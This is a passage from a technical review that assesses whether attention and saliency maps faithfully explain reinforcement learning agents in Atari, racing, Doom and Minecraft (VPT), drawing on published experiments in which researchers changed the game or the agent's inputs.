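Pham and Cangelosi remove the displacement by setting the stride equal to the kernel size. Then *c* is 1, both terms of their formula are zero, and each location depends only on its own block of pixels. The attention layer applies a softmax to these locations and multiplies the features at each one by its weight. A second set of convolutional layers, with overlapping kernels, then prepares the result for the part of the network that chooses actions.

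Trained on 57 Atari games, this design scored about as well as a network with attention and overlapping convolutions throughout. Its scores on the two summary measures were 944% and 157% of human level, compared with 955% and 146% for the other network. Using only the non-overlapping stage lowered the scores to 896% and 134%. Avoiding displacement therefore sacrificed little performance, provided that overlapping layers followed.

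They also looked for displacement in published attention maps from Mott and colleagues' Atari agent. In Space Invaders, one attention head's bright spots are above and to the left of the enemies, and another's are below and to the left. In Riverraid, one head has a spot to the left of a fuel tank, and another has several spots around it.

The two heads are off in different directions, which stretching alone cannot explain because they share one grid. A better explanation is that several locations contain information about the same enemy and each head attends to a different one. Pham and Cangelosi describe this as a one-to-many problem. If so, both heads may be picking up information about the enemy, but a viewer who takes either map literally would conclude that the agent had attended to empty space.

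Besides Atlantis and James Bond, Pham and Cangelosi give examples of unreadable maps from Ice Hockey, Boxing, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber. They attribute these maps to the convolutions, but a map can also look random because the agent learned little. They count a game as learned at any score above 10% of human level.

Their evidence that the new maps are better is their own inspection. They say that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists and that they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate maps for all the games. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that reading heatmaps this way makes it easy to invent explanations after the fact. They add up the saliency on each object and compare the totals with tests of behaviour, because the totals alone cannot show that the policy uses an object.

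Two of Pham and Cangelosi's observations also count against treating clear maps as explanations. They report that the maps are clear whether the agent scores well or badly. And when they took an agent trained on one of two games, Krull and Hero, and ran it on the other, its map still highlighted sensible places. They take this as a sign of reliability, but a layer that brightens any distinctive object would produce the same maps, whether or not the agent had learned how to respond to those objects.

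The layers after the attention layer also affect which features influence the action, and the map doesn't show their effect. In the main version, one of them is a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest number in each small area. Suppose a location has a weight of 0.3 and a feature of 1, and its neighbour has a weight of 0.1 and a feature of 5. Their products are 0.3 and 0.5. If both reached the pooling layer in this form, it would discard the first location, even though that location is brighter on the map. The overlapping convolutions can also amplify, cancel or combine features from different places. The map in Pham and Cangelosi's design therefore shows accurately where the masked features came from, but not which of them the agent used.

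### Why agreement with human gaze measures plausibility

Some researchers compare attention maps with eye-tracking data instead of inspecting the maps themselves. The Atari-HEAD dataset records where people looked while playing games slowed down to give them time to look carefully. Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with these recordings on several measures. One is the map's average brightness at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean, so chance is 0. Another, shuffled AUC, tests whether the map separates the points people looked at in this frame from those they looked at in other frames. Chance is 0.5, and always highlighting the centre doesn't raise the score.

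| Game | Sparse: brightness | Sparse: shuffled AUC | Dense: brightness | Dense: shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.42 |

None of the four designs, these two versions and two earlier ones, was clearly best. Some of the figures are below chance, although Nikulin and colleagues say that all four did better than random. The Sparse maps agree with gaze in every game on the brightness measure, but on shuffled AUC they are close to chance in four of the five games. Part of their apparent agreement may arise because the receptive fields brighten the centre, where people also tend to look.

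A good score against human gaze wouldn't show that the attention map explains the agent's actions. A map that matches where a person looked will seem sensible to people, which makes it plausible. To be faithful, it must reflect what changed the agent's output, and gaze recordings don't measure that.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, provide evidence that an agent's saliency map can partly match human gaze before the agent has learned anything about the game. They made blur saliency maps, not built-in attention maps, for agents in six Atari games and compared them with the output of a network that predicts human gaze. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after, so more than half of the final correlation was present when the agents' networks had random weights.

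Agreement with gaze rose with the score during training, with an average correlation of 0.81. This agreement is a reasonable sign that an agent has learned to respond to the important objects, but it is much weaker evidence about a particular decision. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps matched gaze more closely just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary play. In one frame, both maps highlight Pac-Man and a ghost, yet the agent runs into the ghost.

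Guo and colleagues call this correct attention with a wrong decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, where agreement fell before a loss, they conclude that the agent did not attend to what mattered. This comparison helps find frames worth investigating, but both diagnoses assume that the agent needs to attend to the same objects as a person. Guo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

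Poor agreement with human gaze does not show that a map is wrong either. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The agents' maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. An agent playing Breakout at 0.9999 responded to the counter showing its remaining lives, which people rarely looked at. The map may have correctly shown that this agent's priorities differed from people's.

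Gaze is an incomplete record even of what people use, because they also remember objects and notice them without looking directly at them. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find the parts of the screen that best predict a human player's next action. The network replaced the rest with features from a random frame, which forced it to keep what it needed for the prediction. New agents guided by the resulting maps learned significantly better than agents guided by maps of predicted gaze.

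Researchers still use gaze for comparison. *CR-Eyes* (2026) models how people sample the screen in Atari games and compares the model's gaze with predictions based on Atari-HEAD. The comparison is appropriate in this case because the goal is to imitate how people look at the screen.

### What changing the mask shows about pixels

Itaya and colleagues provided stronger evidence by altering the mask. Inverting it ruined the agent's play, as the previous section described. They repeated the test on a version with separate masks for the policy and the value estimate, again inverting only the policy mask. The mean score fell from 640.0 to 1.8 in Breakout and from 6,701.9 to 280.6 in Seaquest. In Ms. Pac-Man it fell from 5,314.1 to 194.4, below the 247.8 a random agent scored.

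This test cannot detect a misplaced heatmap. It changes the numbers inside the network without using the heatmap, so the scores would have been the same wherever the researchers had drawn the mask. Pasting a fish into Seaquest gave better evidence about position, because the bright area moved to the fish, and the researchers knew which pixels it occupied.

Itaya and colleagues conclude that the value mask shows longer-term features of the game. They altered only the policy mask, so they base this interpretation on pictures of the value mask and on its response when they pasted in a full oxygen gauge. The policy mask changed as soon as the gauge was pasted in, but the value mask covered the whole gauge only in the frames where the submarine dived. In this sequence, the value mask followed the agent's behaviour more closely than the policy mask did.

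The version with two masks was also the only one that learned to refill its oxygen, and its mean score was more than twice that of the others. Itaya and colleagues attribute this to the masks emphasising the oxygen gauge. However, they report only the best of five training runs for each version, so one lucky run could account for the difference. Suppressing the masks only around the gauge would test their explanation.

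### An agent that passes on only ten positions

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, avoid both the displacement and the small weights that leak information from dark areas. Their agent applies attention directly to patches of the image and discards all but the top few:

1. It resizes the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced 4 pixels apart. This gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches.
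2. It computes a key and a query for every patch and compares each patch with all the others. A softmax turns each patch's scores into 529 weights that sum to 1, which Tang and colleagues describe as that patch's vote.
3. It adds up the votes that each patch receives and selects the ten patches with the highest totals.
4. It passes the positions of these ten patches, in the form of 20 coordinates, to a small memory network that chooses the action.

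Gradient-based training cannot easily handle an abrupt step like selecting the top ten, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of the network and favours those with higher scores. The agent has only 3,667 adjustable numbers.

The design gives an exact guarantee. If *p₁* to *p₁₀* are the selected positions and *h* is what the controller (the memory network) carries over from the previous step, then

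*action = g(p₁, …, p₁₀, h)*

The only information the controller receives from a frame is the positions of the ten selected patches, in order. It doesn't receive even the patches' colour. Two frames that produce the same positions in the same order must therefore lead to the same action if the controller's memory is also the same. The heatmap shows exactly where the selected patches are, because no convolution comes before the selection.

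The unselected patches can still affect the action, because all 529 patches help determine which ones are selected.

| Voter | Vote for A | Vote for B | Vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The agent selects B. If a change in C's appearance shifted its vote to 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C, and the other votes stayed the same, A would win by 1.8 to 0.9. The controller would then receive A's position instead of B's, although C was dark on the map before and after the change. In the real agent, 519 of the 529 voters are unselected, like C.

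Memory also limits what the map can explain, as in the agent of Mott and colleagues, because the car may turn in response to positions the controller received several frames earlier. The map also does not show which of the ten positions mattered, since the controller may ignore some of them. This would be unusually easy to test, because a researcher could change one pair of coordinates and see whether the action changed. Tang and colleagues do not report such a test.

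### Racing and shooting with changed backgrounds

Tang and colleagues tested their agent in CarRacing, where it steers a car around a random track, and in DoomTakeCover, where it dodges fireballs. Over 100 runs, it averaged 914 in CarRacing, above the 900 needed to solve the game, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, above the 750 needed.

Most of the selected patches look sensible. In the racing game, they follow the edge of the road and shift to a bend before the car turns. In the shooting game, they cover fireballs, but some also fall on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the player's portrait. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as fixed points for judging the distance to the fireballs. Moving the panel would test this.

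They then changed the scenery without retraining the agent. If the dark parts of the map don't matter, the scores should stay about the same. The table compares the racing agent with a world model, which learns to compress and predict the screen, and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Racing game | Attention agent | World model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 914 | 901 | 865 |
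| Different road and grass colours | 866 | 655 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 446 | 855 |

In the shooting game, higher walls lowered the attention agent's score from 1,125 to 934, while a new floor texture and a sign with text made less difference. The world model lost about three quarters of its score under each of these changes.

These results support the inference from the attention map that the agent can do without the background. They are weaker evidence about the role of patch selection, because PPO, which has no attention layer, lost only 10 points when the red blob was added. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the changes favor attention-based methods and don't alter the important objects.

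Larger changes to the background did make the agent fail. When online videos replaced the grass, the car stopped while the selected patches covered a cat. When random noise replaced it, the patches covered only noise and the average score fell to −58. The background had seemed irrelevant because its plain patches never ranked in the top ten. More striking background patches displaced the road patches, so the controller lost its information about the road.

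They also added a second lane beside the real one. The selected patches moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. Although the agent drove badly, the result is good evidence that the map shows which pixels guide its actions, because the car followed the markings whose positions the controller received.

Tang and colleagues also trained a new agent with the noisy background from the start. It learned to get around the track, with an average score of 577, but its ten patches still covered only noise. The web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* adds that the controller appeared to have learned to avoid the selected places. The score rose to 660 with 20 patches and fell to 452 with 5, as one would expect if each patch marked another place to avoid. The heatmap correctly shows all the new information the controller received, with bright patches marking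 where the car should not go, but someone who saw it would probably call it wrong because it ignores the road.

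## Atari agents: explanations from saliency maps tested by changing the game

Few agents' designs guarantee as much about their heatmaps as Tang and colleagues' ten patches do. For other agents, researchers often check an attention map against a post-hoc saliency map of the same frame, as Mott and colleagues did in Ms. Pac-Man. This check depends on the saliency map, which can misidentify what affects the agent, or identify it correctly and still suggest the wrong explanation.

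### How rarely researchers test what they read off a map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how a game-playing agent behaves. These 11 papers made 46 claims. Atrey and colleagues counted built-in attention as one of four types of saliency map.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested by further evidence |
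|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object removal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. They include claims about the tripwires in Space Invaders and the tunnel in Breakout. The list omits the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest, so the count of zero is slightly unfair to them.

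The object-removal tests show that checking an explanation can take little effort. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the moves it had made in training.

Some claims were too vague to test. One paper claimed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues asked what observation could show this to be false. A testable version would be that the agent fires at divers as often as at sharks.

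Other claims were testable, but nobody had tested them. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, their saliency map marked little besides the agent's own paddle and did not mark the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this one opponent, which they could have tested by changing the opponent.

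### Three stories from Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues propose writing every such story in a fixed form:

*objects X are salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B*

They then changed the game and checked whether the saliency changed as the explanation predicted. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Their agents had the standard convolutional network and no attention layer. They made gradient, blur and object-removal saliency maps for each experiment.

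**The tunnel in Breakout.** A tunnel through the bricks was bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be just as bright. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks, the tunnel became dimmer on the map after a move to the left and brighter after a move to the right. Mirroring the bricks, alone or together with the ball and paddle, did not produce a mirrored map. The tunnel's brightness therefore depended partly on its position.

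In Amidar, the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright in the saliency maps as the agent's character, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to normal. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27 for object-removal maps, and slightly negative for blur maps.

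The maps correctly marked the display as important to this agent. But they gave almost no indication of which changes to the display would hurt the agent's performance most, and only the intervention showed that the agent depended on the display at all.

In Amidar, enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps as they came near, which suggests that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship in the object-removal maps, with correlations between −0.30 and 0.12 for the five enemies. In the blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away themselves, these correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, so something else that varied with distance during normal play probably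 caused most of the pattern.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their evidence supports this, but the tunnel and enemy experiments measured saliency, not behaviour. They refute people's interpretations of the maps without showing that the agent fails to aim at tunnels or avoid enemies. For example, an agent that has only dug tunnels on one side may still aim well on that side.

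### Why changing an object tests more than blurring pixels

A game draws each frame from its internal state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles. Blur saliency alters the frame after the game has drawn it, and the result is usually a picture that no state of the game could produce. The network was not trained on such pictures, so it may be reacting to the blur itself rather than to the object's absence.

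Moving an object in the game produces a frame the agent could encounter in play. Blurring an enemy can show that something about that part of the screen affects the agent, but not whether the agent responds to the enemy's distance, colour or direction of travel. A researcher can change each of these separately in the game, let play continue, and watch what the agent does over the next few seconds.

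Testing saliency maps by changing the game has its own difficulties. Moving one object can change other things that matter, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. They also warn that repeated changes would work poorly on agents with memory, such as the one Mott and colleagues built, because these agents may carry over information from earlier frames.

In Pong, changing one object revealed a weakness that importance maps had not. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary convolutional agents that scored highly. Importance maps for the Pong agent marked the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect. But when they made the opponent's paddle invisible and left it playing as before, the agent could no longer even catch the ball.

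The opponent's program always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by copying the opponent's. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but a viewer would have assumed that the agent was watching both the ball and its opponent, and would have had no reason to expect this failure. Delfosse and colleagues could correct the problem in a version that computes its actions from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, by removing the opponent's position from the inputs.

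### Testing the saliency maps themselves

The experiments so far cast doubt on what people infer from saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tests whether the maps themselves correctly identify the important pixels. It compares five methods that make saliency maps by altering the input, using 1,000 frames from each of four games.

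One test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change a lot. Blur saliency maps changed little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up changes in the scores of all the actions. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

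Their other test covers the whole frame and then uncovers it about 1% at a time, starting with the most salient pixels. If the map is right, the agent's original output should return quickly. The result depended heavily on what covered the frame. The table shows scores for Ms. Pac-Man, based on the agent's estimate of future reward. Higher scores are better.

| Map | Frame covered in black | Frame covered in random noise |
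|---|---|---|
| Made by hiding black squares of the frame | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same maps were nearly six times as good as random ones when the test used black, and worse than random when it used noise. Making the maps with grey squares raised the score under noise to 2.98, but lowered the score under black to about the random level. So such a map shows how sensitive the agent is to one disturbance, and may not generalise to another.

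No method did consistently well. The method of Puri and colleagues was generally best at finding pixels that favoured the chosen action, while hiding squares was better for the value of the situation as a whole. A researcher checking an attention map therefore has to decide whether the map is supposed to explain the action or the value.

### Joint effects and the VisionMask remedy

Methods that disturb one spot at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the action. Suppose an agent fires whenever at least one of two enemies is visible. Blurring either enemy leaves the other in view, so the agent still fires and both enemies stay dark on the saliency map, even though removing both would stop the shot. An attention map that was bright on both enemies would be a better guide to why the agent fires than the saliency map.

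Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring such joint effects. Their alternative, VisionMask, trains a separate network to explain an agent without altering the agent:

1. The network looks at a frame *s* and produces a mask *m* for each possible action, with a number between 0 and 1 at every pixel.
2. It keeps the frame where the mask is high and fills in a background value *r* elsewhere: *s′ = s × m + r × (1 − m)*.
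3. The agent runs on the altered frame, and training adjusts the mask until the agent chooses its original action.
4. Further terms in the training objective keep the mask small and push the agent towards having no preference when it sees only what the mask leaves out.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with other methods on six games and simulators. "Same action" is the percentage of frames in which the agent still chose its original action after masking. Insertion and deletion measure the probability of that action as the most important pixels are added or removed, so a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

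| Environment | Same action: VisionMask | Same action: blur | Insertion: VisionMask | Insertion: blur | Deletion: VisionMask | Deletion: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 16.9 | 67.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 56.4 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 44.6 | 34.3 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 46.1 | 62.8 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 39.1 |
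| VizDoom | 87.8 | 75.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 20.7 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 92.7 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 20.9 |

The first comparison favors VisionMask, because VisionMask is trained on exactly what it measures, whereas blur maps were not designed as masks. Insertion and deletion are fairer tests. On these, VisionMask leads by a wide margin in Super Mario Bros., Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man and by a small one in Highway driving. The scores still depend on the fill-in value, since the insertion score in Super Mario Bros. fell from 67.5 to 51.7 when black replaced the background value.

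Zuo and colleagues also removed objects that the masks had highlighted. In one Seaquest frame, the mask covered a shark and the oxygen bar, and the submarine stopped firing when they removed the shark. They did not report removing the oxygen bar, so its role in the decision to fire is unknown. In Super Mario Bros., removing a piranha plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right. These are single examples, but unlike the percentages, they link the highlighted object to the choice between two actions.

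### Why a sufficient mask need not be the only one

A mask is sufficient if the agent acts as before when it sees only what the mask keeps. In the example with two enemies, a mask that keeps either one is sufficient, so a person shown only one such mask would wrongly think the other enemy was irrelevant. VisionMask's last training term discourages masks that keep only one enemy, because the enemy left out would still make the agent fire.

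But that term does not guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the agent fires when at least two of three enemies are visible. A mask over any two is sufficient, and the third enemy alone is not enough to make the agent fire. Three masks therefore pass both requirements, and each omits an enemy that matters as much as the other two. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls an explanation "complete" if it is both sufficient and necessary, but by that definition this example has three complete explanations.

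In image classifiers, different parts of an image are often each enough to support the same classification. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 photographs into 49 patches each and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even though the sets could share at most one patch. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some sufficient sets may be artefacts of deleting the rest of the input.

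An earlier experiment shows the same problem in agents. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mask by minimising

*½ ‖π(masked frame) − π(frame)‖² + α ‖m‖₁*

Here *π* gives the agent's action, and *α* sets the penalty for keeping more of the image. For one simulated driving agent, raising *α* shrank the mask from all the lane markings to the inner edges of the nearest ones. The agent itself did not change, so the size of the bright area depended partly on the researchers' choice of *α*.

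The masked agent also drove better than the original on nine of ten maps, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the mask removes irrelevant information. But if removing the background improves the driving, the background was affecting the original agent, so the mask leaves out information that someone investigating the agent's mistakes would need.

### A weakness that saliency predicted in Breakout

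Saliency maps can still lead to successful predictions. Beylier and colleagues tracked what they call attention in agents throughout training. They use the term for saliency added up over all the pixels of an object and averaged over 50 frames, which gives each object a share. Their agents have no attention layer, so these shares are not attention weights. To compute saliency, they mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards through the layers to the pixels.

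In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. For agents trained with A2C and PPO, two other algorithms, the share was about 20%. If the shares reflect what the agents depend on, changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

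*Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal*

For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, so the agents lost nearly all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed around 0. As a control, the researchers altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, changing a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect with any of the four algorithms. They trained ten agents with each algorithm, so the result does not depend on a single network.

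The algorithms differ in many ways, and one of these could have caused both the high saliency and the fragility. Beylier and colleagues therefore varied the size of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

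This is good evidence that the shares can reveal a dependence that the game score doesn't show. The evidence concerns an agent's general habits, not its reason for a particular move, and recolouring tests only whether the agent depends on the bricks looking familiar. Three other saliency methods also showed heavy reliance on the bricks, though the exact shares varied. In a custom version of Pong, these three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background.

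### What a match with a saliency map establishes

When an attention map and a saliency map are bright in the same place, the network probably read information from that area and its output was sensitive to the kind of disturbance used to make the saliency map. This makes it less likely that the bright spot is an attention sink or that the heatmap is badly misplaced. The overlap is stronger evidence if the saliency map outperforms a random one under several kinds of disturbance, and if someone measures the overlap instead of judging it by eye.

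A match between an attention map and a saliency map does not show what the agent used the information for. In Pong, both maps could highlight the ball and the two paddles whether the agent tracks the ball or copies its opponent. The maps can also match because both highlight any distinctive object. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, since saliency can miss two enemies when either one alone would trigger a shot.

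The comparison by Mott and colleagues in Ms. Pac-Man gives their attention maps only limited support. Their saliency map for the policy used the blur method, so it is open to the criticism that this method adds up changes across all the actions. Their saliency map for the value estimate avoids that problem because there is only one output. Moving a ghost into the corridor that the second attention head highlights, once per episode to limit the effect of memory, would show whether the ghost changes the agent's predicted return, its next move or both.

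## A Minecraft agent: attention to past frames

VPT, the Minecraft agent that Baker and colleagues trained on online videos and then by reinforcement learning, applies attention to past frames, whereas attention maps of Atari and racing agents mark places on the screen. VPT's weights show which past frames the network read, but not which part of the picture mattered in any of them.

### Six seconds of memory

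The version Jucys and colleagues studied has about 250 million parameters and plays at 20 frames per second. An image-processing network turns each frame into a single list of numbers, and four attention layers, each with 16 heads, process these lists. Every head spreads its weights over 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play.

The current frame can also influence the agent's action without passing through attention. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the current frame's own representation, so a tree in view can lead to an attack even if no head gives that frame any weight. VPT therefore lacks the bottleneck that made the attention maps of Mott and colleagues' Atari agent a fair guide to where it gets its information.

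In the deeper layers, each remembered frame already contains information from earlier frames. Each of the four layers reaches back 6.4 seconds, so something from about 25 seconds ago could still affect an action, although no head can attend to it directly. Jucys and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they inserted one frame of an open inventory menu into a recording. The action probabilities still differed after the frame had left the 128-frame window, but only by about 0.1%.

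The agent's task is to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which involves chopping trees, crafting a series of tools, smelting iron and finding diamonds. Baker and colleagues report that it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. A successful run takes the agent at least three minutes, so Jucys and colleagues wanted to know how it keeps track of its progress with such a short memory.

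### Recent frames and key frames

They plotted the attention weights over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, taking the largest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each remembered frame. The last three or four frames always received a lot of attention. So did a few older ones, which they call key frames, and some heads kept attending to these as they got older. Key frames include those just after the agent destroyed a block of dirt or cobblestone, and one showing the notification that appears when it makes a stone pickaxe.

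Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames show the immediate past, while the key frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached. They call this speculative, and the plot gives it limited support. The plot shows the maximum over all heads, so a frame looks important even if only one of the 64 heads gives it a large weight. Some key frames could also be attention sinks, which receive large weights but carry little content. Removing only a key frame from the memory would test the idea, but they do not report doing this.

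Some heads' attention closely tracks events in the game. Head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2, with layers counted from zero) attends to the current frame when the agent looks up to chop the logs above it. Head 0.8 attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory menu is open. Inserting the inventory frame gave firmer evidence that content can attract attention, because head 0.1 then put most of its weight on that frame for nearly as long as it stayed in memory.

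### A pattern that does not depend on the picture

Head 1.2 mostly attends to every fourth frame. Jucys and colleagues showed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, and the pattern was still there.

The formula for the weights shows how this can happen. VPT's attention scores depend on how long ago a frame occurred as well as on its content. In simplified form, the score of frame *i* at time *t* is

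*sᵢ = q · kᵢ + b(t − i)*

where *b* is a learned adjustment for the frame's age. Once identical frames fill the memory, *q · kᵢ* is the same for all of them. The softmax ignores a number added to every score, so the weights become

*aᵢ = exp(b(t − i)) / Σⱼ exp(b(t − j))*

Only the frames' ages are left in this formula, so the head would give a frame the same weight whatever it showed. A large weight on a frame with a tree in it is therefore no evidence that the head selected the frame because of the tree. The tree could still influence the action, because the head passes on the content of whatever frame it selects.

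The pattern does not come from the training set-up either, since VPT, unlike many game-playing agents, did not skip or stack frames in groups of four. It may come from the animation of the character's arm, which repeats every four frames during an attack. Jucys and colleagues saw the same rhythm in the outputs of head 2.2. If head 1.2 learned its interval from this animation, it still attends at that interval when the arm is not moving.

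### Removing the memory

Jucys and colleagues tested whether the agent needs its memory by resetting that memory at every time step, so the network received only the current frame. The agent barely reached a tree, slowly chopped a single log and never crafted anything.

This shows that VPT depends on its memory, but not that it depends on the key frames, because the reset removed the recent frames too. The reset also made every frame look like the first one of an episode, and VPT normally starts an episode by heading for the nearest tree. Part of the failure may therefore come from the agent repeatedly starting over.

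A milder test replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red, filling the whole window with useless images. The probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames of normal input, while the probabilities of camera movements took much longer to recover. The agent was facing a tree at the time, so it may not have needed its memory to keep chopping. The attention patterns revealed little about the disruption.

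### Removing heads and single outputs

In earlier work, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) tested whole heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Doing this to head 0.9 greatly changed the agent's score for attacking relative to other actions, but the agent completed its tasks about as well as before. Other heads may have compensated, as happens in language models, or the change may have been too small to matter when the agent was already very likely to attack.

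Jucys and colleagues then tried much smaller changes. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent punches a villager standing under some leaves and then looks up to chop logs. Each of the 64 heads outputs 128 numbers, for a total of 8,192. For each frame, they set these numbers to zero one at a time and recorded how the action probabilities changed. The network always gives the same probabilities for the same frames, so these changes were not due to chance.

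The most influential numbers in the first layer belonged to head 0.9, which agrees with the earlier result. But removals had a meaningful effect only when the agent was undecided about whether to attack.

Each number removed in this experiment combines information from all the frames in memory, so the experiment cannot show whether any key frame mattered. It is easy to mistake for a test of attention to individual frames because there are also 128 frames in memory.

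### Why certainty hides an effect

The way a network turns scores into probabilities explains at least part of this result. For an action with probability *p*, the log odds are

*z = ln(p / (1 − p))*

A small change Δ*z* in the log odds changes the probability by about

*Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.0001 when *p* is 99.99%, a level that VPT often exceeds when it faces a tree. The table shows the effect of a removal that lowers the log odds of attacking by 1.

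| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in percentage points | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.62 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The removal changes the network's preference by the same amount in all three rows, but it noticeably changes the probabilities only in the second.

Jucys and colleagues argue that their finding is not just a result of this compression, because log probabilities showed almost the same pattern. But log probabilities make changes easier to see only near 0%. Changes near 100% still look small, as the last row shows. The one difference they report is that log probabilities showed some effect at the start of the episode, when the agent was very unlikely to attack, as the arithmetic would lead us to expect. Measuring log odds would show whether the removals really have less effect when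 the agent is certain.

The same problem affects any test that removes attention and measures the change in an action's probability. If the agent was nearly certain, a tiny change does not show that the attended item was irrelevant. In the film review example from Jain and Wallace, shuffling the attention weights moved a probability of 0.01 by a median of 0.006. The same shift in log odds would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.62 or 0.28, depending on its direction.

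Probability is still the right measure for finding out whether the agent would have acted differently. Log odds are better for finding out whether an item supported the action, and Jenner and colleagues used them to measure the effect of an attention weight in their chess network. In either case, researchers should report how certain the agent was before the change and include moments when it was undecided.

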